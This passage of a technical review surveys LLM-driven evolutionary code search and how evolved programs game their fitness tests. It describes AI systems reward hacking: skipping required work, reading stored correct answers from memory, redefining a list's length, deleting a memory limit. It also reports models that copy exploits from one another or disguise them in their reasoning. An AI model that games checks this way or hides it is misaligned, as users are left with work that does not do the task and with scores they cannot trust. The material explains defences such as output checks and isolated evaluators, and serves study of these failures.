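AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be used twice on 4×4 matrices, first treating each as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and then multiplying the blocks themselves, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call their method the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting for 56 years.

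The words "in this setting" matter, because a method with 48 multiplications already existed for matrices of ordinary numbers. It relies on an identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The left side takes two multiplications and the right side takes three, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused across a whole row or column of the answer. A 4×4 product has 16 entries, and each needs two of the large products, for 32 multiplications. The four rows and four columns need two more each, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

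Winograd's identity works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, because expanding the right side gives y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂. These products are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method can't multiply blocks. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can, which makes them useful for large matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, a computer can apply the 4×4 method at five nested levels. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level then reduces the total by 1 − (48/49)⁵, or about 10 per cent.

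Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but these can't be applied recursively. They also cite an earlier method with 47 that works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Their claim is correct for methods that work recursively on ordinary numbers, but press reports often left out that qualification. In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on a Julia programming language forum, one user asks whether better methods already existed for real numbers. AlphaEvolve's method also gives exact answers for real matrices, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers, which are slower to multiply. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic later converted it to use only rational numbers.

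AlphaEvolve also reduced the best known number of multiplications for 13 other matrix sizes. The largest percentage saving was for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one, where the count fell from 66 to 63, or 4.5 per cent. These counts exclude additions and the time a computer spends moving data, so a lower count doesn't guarantee a faster program.

### A collection of 67 problems

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tested AlphaEvolve more broadly, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. One improvement was on the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve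 also found an optimal arrangement for a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

In some cases AlphaEvolve generalized solutions for a few problem sizes into a formula for every size. Such a formula needs a proof, so the team combined AlphaEvolve with two other Google systems, Deep Think for mathematical reasoning and AlphaProof for formal proofs.

Mathematicians did much of the work in such projects. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. A list of finished results leaves out this work, so the search looks more automatic than it was.

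### Google's figures and the general release

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. Garattoni's *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos* gives the company's figures for two of these projects. Changes to Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's servers, saved 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and other changes made training new Gemini models 1 per cent faster.

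Both figures are plausible, and small percentages are worth a lot at Google's scale. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements without Google's workloads and earlier code, and they can't tell how much a team of engineers would have gained with the same time and computers. The figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the cap set or the matrix methods.

Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, after private preview and early access. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, lists logistics, semiconductors, genomics and financial services among the fields covered by the early tests.

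In May 2026, Google announced Computational Discovery, an experimental tool that combines AlphaEvolve with Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), another system that writes and scores many versions of a program. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a paper in *Nature* describes 14 ERA models that forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. ERA also produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-designed ones on a public leaderboard. Peer review and the public leaderboard make these results easier to trust than Google's claims about its internal savings. Still, a system that tries thousands of programs will find some that do well partly by luck, so the best test of the forecasting models would be an outbreak that began after they were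 finished.

### What changes during a run

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied how searches reach record results. They collected the complete histories of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical problems such as circle packing, and ten came from programming contests on the Japanese site AtCoder. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 distinct programs in total.

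Most of those programs were not ancestors of their run's best program. The chain of parents from a run's best program back to the start had a median length of six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Half of the contest runs found their best program before the midpoint of the run.

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers such as a step size but not the algorithm. The odds that an edit improved the score were 3.58 times as high if it added or removed an outside library, and 1.55 times as high if it replaced a core part of the algorithm. The library figure is shaky because it rests on only 104 edits, and a researcher's check found that this was the only type the model didn't label reliably. Tuning was less likely to help than these two types,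 but it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

The model also kept restoring deleted code. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines it added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. In one lineage, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, a later edit restored 0.99992, and further edits removed and restored it once more.

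The 30 per cent probably overstates the waste. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ from earlier ones only in their numbers. Restoring a line can also be right if deleting it was a mistake. The form of the edits also seems to affect how much code is repeated. On one contest problem, lines that repeated old code with new numbers made up 20 per cent of the changed code when a model wrote diffs, but only 2 per cent when it rewrote the whole program.

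In EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of their runs and had a language model pick out up to eight adjustable numbers in each. They then tuned only those numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which values to try next. With 24 trials per program, tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared 15 programs from mathematical tasks with the final best of the same run, and 13 of the tuned programs matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run on a geometry problem had ended with a score of 0.521, and tuning one of its earlier programs produced a score of 0.886.

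On these tasks, then, much of the later part of a run was an inefficient way to adjust numbers. Evolution still contributed the programs that the optimiser tuned. The sample is also small. If the 15 programs were a random sample, a result of 13 would be compatible with a true rate of about 60 to 98 per cent.

Pelleriti and colleagues also replayed 36 breakthroughs by giving a model each original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran and were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76 per cent of the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but a program can reach 76 per cent of the original's score without reproducing any of the gain. In circle packing, 76 per cent of the record would be about 2.0, far below the 2.541 that an unremarkable program reaches.

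Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of framework and contest problem on AtCoder's private tests, which the search had not used. By their counts, the program chosen by the search did better than the starting program in nine cases, worse in nine and the same in twelve. Only three of the nine losses exceeded 200 rating points, and some were as small as one or three. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

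According to the paper's table, three of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems: EvoX on three of eight, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six. The paper's summary gives the count as two. With so few problems per framework, a single result can move a framework across the 30 per cent threshold, so the total of nine losses in 30 is more useful.

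### Leaving evolution out

A direct way to measure what evolution adds is to run the same search without it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried this with two simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. *Independent sampling* repeatedly gives the model the same prompt and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* has the model write programs in batches of 20, with three programs from the previous batch in each new prompt, and starts afresh after ten batches.

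Sequential sampling picks those three programs at random from the ones that ran without errors, so it has a population and a variation operator but no selection for fitness. A low-scoring program that runs is as likely to appear in the next prompt as the best one, and the scores are used only at the end, when the user picks the best program.

Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods, sequential sampling and independent sampling, a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Here are five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

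| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

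ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so luck could explain some of the differences. The comparison otherwise seems fair to ShinkaEvolve, since its lead developer helped with the runs and Risi works at Sakana AI, the company behind it.

The methods used the same prompts, which contained as little expert advice as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in one of three runs with the plain prompt, and in all three with its usual prompt, which is full of hints about packing circles. But both simple methods did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the plain one, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written it to prevent the mistakes their system tends to make.

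Changing how the problem was formulated had a larger effect than changing the search. One of the nine problems asks for a function that makes a certain constant as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting the same few coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more coefficients and rescaled the formula to avoid rounding errors. With these changes, all three cheaper methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the previous one. They note that Georgiev and his co-authors had similarly found that a better formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could decide whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck.

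Both simple methods also did well on contest problems, beating ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten with 50 programs each. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an agent built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling did so in only two. First drafts almost never ran in these competitions, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let the simple methods use the error messages to repair their programs.

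They also searched for *scaffolds*, the code around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools and workflow, and tested them on questions from a mathematics competition. Every search method chose scaffolds that scored more than 10 points lower on new questions than on the ones used in the search. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer did better than all of them. After ten repeated evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 per cent chance of beating the one from independent sampling. The searches had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by luck, as one would expect when many candidates are tested on only 90 questions. Retesting the most promising candidates more thoroughly found a better scaffold without any change to the search.

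The tuning result in EvoTrace raises the question of whether language models are good at adjusting numbers. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), Ferreira and colleagues compared them with classical optimisers at tuning the training of a small language model. The classical methods did better when both could change only a fixed list of settings. Letting the language model edit the training code directly closed much of the gap. This suggests using the model to change a program's structure and an ordinary optimiser to set its constants.

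### When evolution should matter more

These comparisons used small budgets. EvoTrace stopped after 100 iterations and ShinkaEvolve's $20 paid for 500 to 800, while AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples and may take many hours to test one program. Selection and archives should help most in long runs, after the easy improvements have run out. Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were at least as large as usual in published work. They also cite a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, which spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple evolutionary method competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems. That is some evidence that the result holds at larger budgets, but searching for proofs is a different task from searching for constructions.

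Stronger language models could make evolution less useful, because they can more often write a complete solution at the first attempt, or more useful, because they may make better use of earlier programs and feedback. AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models, but independent sampling presumably would too, so this doesn't show which effect is larger. Open systems are catching up. *CodeEvolve* reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and emphasises how well open-weight models did for their cost. General models have also solved open problems outside the AlphaEvolve line of work. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* credits OpenAI's models with solving many problems posed by Erdős and with proving that non-sofic groups exist, a longstanding question in algebra.

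How much evolution helps may depend most on the type of problem. On the kissing number, all three $20 searches fell more than 150 spheres short of AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues explain that models tend at first to write the whole arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, so this problem should reward a search that builds on earlier work. A single attempt also seems unlikely to produce AlphaEvolve's matrix program, which took 15 successive mutations.

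Novikov and colleagues tested evolution on these two problems by giving the model the same starting program every time, and the results were worse than with the full system. This is the best evidence that evolution helped produce AlphaEvolve's records, but the test removed both the selection of good programs and the model's ability to build on earlier ones. Sequential sampling removes only the selection. Running it on the kissing number with AlphaEvolve's model, prompt and budget would show whether selection matters there or whether showing the model some earlier programs is enough.

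## How evolved programs exploit their fitness tests

An evolutionary search builds on high-scoring programs, and a program can sometimes score high without doing its task. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to search for ways to save memory in language models. A model that reads a prompt stores intermediate results for every token, and for a long prompt these can take up as much memory as the model itself. The evolved programs had to choose which tokens' results to drop. The evaluator measured how well the model could still answer questions about the prompt.

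Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6 when set to drop 88 per cent of the tokens. This was suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with no tokens dropped. Both programs were in fact keeping every token. They ranked the tokens by importance, but a mutation had removed the step that kept only the top-ranked ones, and the evaluator did not check how many tokens were left. With the missing step restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

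### What counts as reward hacking

The cache programs are an example of reward hacking, because they got a high score through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. The term doesn't imply an intention to cheat. The mutation could easily have been a mistake, and it survived because it scored well.

Overfitting differs from exploiting a fitness test because a held-out test can expose it. The cache programs would have passed a held-out test. They scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, including questions the search hadn't used, because a model that keeps everything does well on any question. Some programs both overfit and exploit the test, such as the GenProg patches that deleted a crashing feature.

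Other programs do the task and get a correct score, but still disappoint the user. Cheng and colleagues asked OpenEvolve for a better way to schedule database transactions as they arrive, and it returned the best published method, probably because the model had seen the paper in training. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, found that some verifiers led AlphaEvolve towards unwanted trivial solutions. In such cases the user has to ask for something else, or ask more precisely.

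Whether an evolved solution is legitimate or a hack depends on what the user meant. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly, and some grew tall and fell over. Falling over is a legitimate way to move fast, so it is a hack only if the task was to walk.

### When a substitute score is safe to optimise

A fitness function usually stands in for something the user can't measure directly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a substitute, or *proxy*, can lead a search astray. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average and J₂(π) its proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

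J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, because it then never ranks a worse result for the owner above a better one.

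The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because average reward changes in proportion to how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless the two rewards weight these actions in the same proportions, some small change in how often they are taken will raise one reward and lower the other. The result still holds if only policies that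 score well on the proxy are allowed. For any finite set of policies, however, there is at least one useful unhackable pair of rewards.

A program search tests a finite number of programs, so the theorem doesn't mean that every fitness function will fail. It also doesn't show how likely a search is to reach the bad pair, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and counts a result as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under that policy. In a program search, the natural base would be the starting program. The looser definition covers the cases that do real damage, but it would miss a program that improved slightly on the starting program and got most of its score from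 a loophole.

### Missing checks

The simplest flaw is a requirement that the evaluator never checks. Some large language models divide their work among many sub-networks, called experts, which run on several processors. Cheng and colleagues evolved programs to spread the experts so that the processors were about equally busy. One program balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In another problem, programs had to send data to several clouds cheaply, and one cut the cost by 90 per cent by leaving out some of the data.

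These evaluators measured how efficiently a program provided a service, but didn't check whether the program still provided the whole service. Doing less work is usually the easiest way to improve efficiency, so this kind of flaw is particularly common when programs compete on speed or cost.

Evolved programs have long exploited their fitness tests. In 2018, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many other researchers collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program. The test checked only that the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list.

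### Weak simulators and loose arithmetic

A simulator can reward behaviour that would be impossible in reality. Some of Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in the simplified physics, which gave them free energy when they twitched parts of their bodies. In another case from the 2018 collection, a program controlled the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned the program a nearly perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot.

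Testing on real hardware removes such errors but can introduce others. Skalse and colleagues mention an attempt to evolve a circuit that would produce its own oscillating signal. The evolved circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers, so it would have been useless anywhere else.

Mathematical evaluators have a similar weakness when they replace an exact condition with an approximate one. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited verifiers that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at each of those points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.

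A small tolerance can matter when records differ only in the later decimal places. Suppose an evaluator for the 26-circle problem lets circles overlap each other or the edge of the square by up to 0.00001. A program could then add 0.000005 to every radius in a valid packing, raising the total by 0.00013. The published results for AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, 2.63586 and 2.63598, differ by slightly less than that. Nothing suggests that either system gained its score this way, but such a small difference means little unless someone checks the packings exactly.

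### Answers within reach

Sometimes a program can get the correct answers from the evaluator. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved code for Nvidia's graphics processors, and claimed that its programs were often 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Users soon found problems, and one reported that a program with a huge claimed speed-up was about three times slower than the original.

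The evaluator ran a trusted program first and then compared its output with the candidate's. A candidate could receive a block of memory that still held the trusted program's results and return them as its own. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust and promised to revise its paper. Having a correctness check wasn't enough. The best warning was an implausibly large speed-up, which outsiders could investigate because Sakana AI had published the programs.

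### Altered measurements

A program can also change how the evaluator measures it. One of the mathematicians interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* said that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but that function may still rely on a length method that the candidate wrote. The packing evaluator shown earlier counts bins with `len(bins)`. A candidate could put every item in a proper bin, return the bins in a custom list whose length method returns zero, and get a perfect score, unless the sandbox converts the result to plain data first.

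Cheng and colleagues saw a different exploit while evolving programs that place language models on graphics processors. OpenEvolve was rewriting the whole file, and one rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. This caused an error, but the program caught it and carried on without a limit. Cheng and colleagues found that such exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could submit only small edits.

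But small edits don't guarantee safety. In a later run by Poudel and colleagues, OpenEvolve again removed the step that limited the number of tokens, this time from code it wasn't supposed to change. Comments in the file marked which part the model could edit, but OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention them, and the code that applied the edits didn't enforce them.

GenProg's programs also exploited the way tests measured them. When a test limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses almost none.

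### Why search finds rare flaws

Most of these exploits look unlikely in advance. Whoever writes the evaluator tests it on a few programs, perhaps a good one and some obviously bad ones, and all get sensible scores. A search then tries thousands of programs, so it can find exploits that the first few did not reveal.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit and the candidates are independent. The chance that n candidates include at least one exploit is

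1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the fitness test, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates exploits it is 9.5 per cent, so someone who reads 100 programs before the run will probably see nothing wrong. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 1,000 candidates and to more than 99 per cent with 5,000. FunSearch used about two million samples to solve one of its problems. In a run of that size, about 20 candidates would exploit a flaw that only one in 100,000 exploits.

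The search reports the program with the highest score, so a single exploit can become the result if it outscores every genuine program. Genuine progress tends to slow down as a run goes on, while the gain from an exploit doesn't shrink. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, the best program at iteration 1,073 was genuine and scored 90.7, but an exploit replaced it at iteration 1,264 with a score of 95.6. The researchers would have missed the genuine program, which was better, if they had looked only at the final winner.

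Real candidates aren't independent. A language model that keeps writing the same few programs may never find an exploit that differs from them, however long the search runs. But if its training favors a certain shortcut, that shortcut will turn up far more often than one time in 1,000.

### How an exploit spreads

Once a program gets a high score through an exploit, selection makes it a parent. Under CodeEvolve's rank rule, the top program in a population of 100 is chosen as a parent about 19 per cent of the time. If nine in ten of its children inherit the exploit, the share of new candidates with an exploit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 17 per cent. When programs with related exploits hold the top ten places, they are chosen 56 per cent of the time.

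When a language model writes the new programs, an exploit can also spread to programs that don't descend from the one it first appeared in. ShinkaEvolve's prompt contains the parent and six other programs, and the model can copy an exploit from any of them. If a tenth of the stored programs contain an exploit and all seven are drawn at random, 52 per cent of prompts will include at least one such program. The share would probably be higher in practice, since the system favours programs with high scores.

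An exploit may also change the scores of programs that don't contain it. In another case from the 2018 collection, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files. Because of how the test was written, every program then got a perfect score, so the scores could no longer be used to select among them.

### Copying between coding agents

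In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured how readily language models copy exploits from one another. They trained small open models on programming problems with a test that programs could cheat. They then took programs written by two of the resulting models, which cheated often, and showed them to 14 other models, asking each to solve new problems. The example programs came from other tasks, so a model could copy the exploit but not the solution.

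A program counted as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one. The table gives results for six commercial models that were given ten programs from the more influential source. The last column covers only problems where the first attempt failed and the model could try again with the test's error messages.

| Model | Hacks at the first attempt | Problems with a hack in later attempts |
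|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The figures in the last column vary between runs, by more than 15 percentage points for some models. Still, GPT-5.5 seems to copy the exploit almost never at the first attempt, but much more often once it has failed and received feedback. Evolutionary coding agents give their models feedback all the time, so the last column may be the better guide to them. Results also depended on the exploit. After seeing ten programs from the other source, which used a cruder trick, no commercial model copied that trick in more than about 19 per cent of first attempts.

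Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each model saw only programs written by the one before. Across all the problems, correct programs generally diluted the exploits. But on problems that a model could solve at most half the time, exploits often persisted after their original source was gone. In one set of chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more exploits at later steps, and the comments defending them became more frequent and more persuasive.

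A simple formula explains why difficulty matters. Let x be the small share of passing programs that are hacks, and suppose the model sees k of them. The chance that one of the k is a hack is about kx. If the model copies a single hack with probability θ, it produces a new hack in about kxθ of its attempts. It also solves the problem honestly in a share u of its attempts. The share of hacks among the new passing programs is therefore about

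(kθ/u) · x.

An exploit spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.05, kθ/u is 0.5 on a problem that the model solves half the time, so the exploit dies out. On a problem that the model solves a tenth of the time, kθ/u is 2.5 and the exploit spreads, although the model is no more likely to copy it.

The formula assumes that every passing program is equally likely to be shown, but evolutionary search shows high-scoring programs more often. If an exploit is three times as likely to appear in a prompt as an average program, the factor triples, and the exploit spreads in both examples. Competition from honest programs may also offer less protection in such a search. When Hu and colleagues had a model combine several candidates into a final answer, hacks almost disappeared if an honest candidate had also passed. But every passing program in that experiment had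 the same score, while in a search the exploit often has the best score.

These rates describe copying from models the researchers had trained to cheat, so they don't show how often an ordinary search produces the first exploit.

### When the model can reason about the test

Random mutation can find flaws in a fitness test without searching for them. Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction by testing each mutant separately and removing those that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and not reproduce there. When he made the test look like the normal environment, they evolved to slow down at random, so some of them passed.

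A language model can find a flaw much faster, because its training data includes a great deal about how testing software works. Its prompt may also include the evaluator's code or error messages that show what the test checks. If this raises the chance that a candidate contains an exploit from one in 1,000 to one in ten, ten candidates are about as likely to include one as 1,000 were before. A model can also write an exploit that needs several matching changes at once. Deleting the memory limit would have crashed the program if the same rewrite hadn't also handled the error. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls AlphaEvolve's exploits "particularly ingenious" for this reason.

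Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. Hu and colleagues trained four small models with prompts that described the exploits, and some of the prompts prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating, but the models still learned to cheat during training. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the models about the exploits in earlier training instead of in the prompt. Two of the models then hid or disguised the exploit in nearly all the written reasoning that accompanied their cheating, and the other two did so in about 30 per cent.

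### How often models do it unprompted

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and eight models from Chinese developers 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. The agents could read the code but not change it, and Gui had removed the official fixes and blocked the network. Nearly every model still tried to find an existing answer on some tasks. These attempts were rare on the easier tasks and more common on the hardest.

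This is good evidence that many current models behave this way, but it doesn't give a general rate. Gui chose the tasks because they were hard, ran each model only three times per task, and counted attempts that could not succeed. The definition is also broad, and some of the file searches classed as the most serious kind of cheating could have been ordinary checks for installed software.

Hu and colleagues found a lower rate in their control runs, where the coding models worked from plans written by a model that hadn't learned to cheat. The coding models produced confirmed hacks on at most 1 per cent of problems, and most produced none. The researchers checked for only three known exploits on contest-style problems, so other tests may be easier to cheat. Even a low rate can matter in a long search. If 0.2 per cent of candidates were exploits, a run of 1,000 independent candidates would have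 an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one.

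## Protecting the fitness test

Most exploits depend on a specific gap in the evaluator, and the gap is usually easy to close once someone knows about it. But a search tries far more programs than anyone can read, so users also need protection against exploits they haven't thought of.

### Output checks

The evaluator should take only the answer from a candidate and work out everything else itself. In the 26-circle problem, the candidate returns the centres and radii, and the evaluator adds up the radii and checks for overlaps.

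Poudel and colleagues added a check of this kind after two of their cache programs kept every token. A program must now return exactly the permitted number of token positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. The evaluator treats any other output as invalid before it measures quality.

This takes almost no computing time, but a check can be too strict. If a program may keep 12 per cent of a 4,096-token prompt, the limit is 491 tokens. The best method Poudel and colleagues found keeps tokens in blocks of 20, so it would keep 24 blocks, or about 480 tokens, and fail a check for exactly 491. They use a looser rule for programs of this kind. An upper limit of 491 would also work, since it would allow a program to keep 480 tokens but not all 4,096.

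Sometimes mathematics limits how high an honest score can be. Circles that fit in a square of area 1 without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, so their squared radii add up to at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all the radii are equal, which gives

Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Any score above 2.88 is therefore an error. An exploit that scores 2.64 would still pass this test. No output check covers an unwritten requirement. Cheng and colleagues recommend combining several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests designed to make cheating programs fail.

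### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

A check is useless if a candidate can change or skip it. When Cheng and colleagues evolved teams of language-model agents, some candidates bypassed a stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the full task.

AlphaEvolve keeps the evaluation function outside the code it can edit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces Vesper, a system built around autonomous coding agents. Vesper stores the algorithm and the evaluation code in the same repository, and its agents can read and write any file in their workspace. In some runs on the 26-circle problem, the highest recorded score was above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues don't explain how the programs produced these scores, but an evaluator that loaded a clean copy of its own files for every test and checked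 the circles itself couldn't have returned them.

If the candidate and the evaluator run in the same process, the candidate can tamper with the evaluator even when its files are protected, because Python code can replace another function in memory. The candidate should therefore run in a separate process and return only plain numbers and text. Starting a process adds a small delay, which hardly matters for a test that takes minutes but can be longer than a test that takes milliseconds. The evaluator should also run the candidate before computing the correct answers, so that the candidate can't find them in memory. These measures don't stop exploits that need no access to the evaluator, such as keeping every token.

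### Limiting which lines may change

Cheng and colleagues found that full-file rewrites led to more frequent and subtler reward hacking than diffs. They illustrate this with two cases, the deleted memory limit and the program that left out some of the data, rather than with rates. In both, the rewrite changed something outside the model's task. They argue that diffs can prevent such changes by keeping the important code outside the editable region, so the evaluator has fewer errors to catch.

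This works only if the software enforces the boundary, and the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used didn't. The memory-limit case also came from OpenEvolve, so the advantage of diffs may come partly from models leaving most of the file alone rather than from enforcement. Poudel and colleagues propose adding about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt telling the model the rule. Another solution is to copy only the editable region of each candidate into a clean file, which protects the rest even when the model rewrites everything.

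Edit limits can also rule out good programs that need a different structure. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with diffs and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that doesn't need to evolve. But restricting edits to a small region doesn't always hurt. When Poudel and colleagues allowed edits only to the formula that ranks tokens, a 500-iteration run reached 90.1, compared with 73.4 for an earlier run of the same length. The new version also spelled out useful measurements that the earlier run had never used, so the restriction may not be what helped.

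Limiting which code a model can edit doesn't prevent exploits within the code it can edit. The first two cache programs that kept every token were missing a step from code that the model was allowed to change.

### Exact arithmetic and proof checkers

An evaluator that works with rounded numbers needs a small tolerance, and a program can gain from it. With exact fractions, no tolerance is necessary. Two circles don't overlap if

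(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²,

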